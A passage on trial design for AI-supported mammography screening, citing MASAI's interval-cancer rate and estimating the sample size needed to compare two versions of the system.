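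Only a randomised trial could show how clinicians behave under each version and what happens to their patients. It would measure interval cancers, late-stage cancers, false alarms and clinicians' time. MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, recorded 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women in its control group. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference from that rate would need about 200,000 women in each group, for a total nearly four times MASAI's. Researchers could reduce the number by randomising only the women whom the two versions would handle differently, because everyone else would receive the same care either way.
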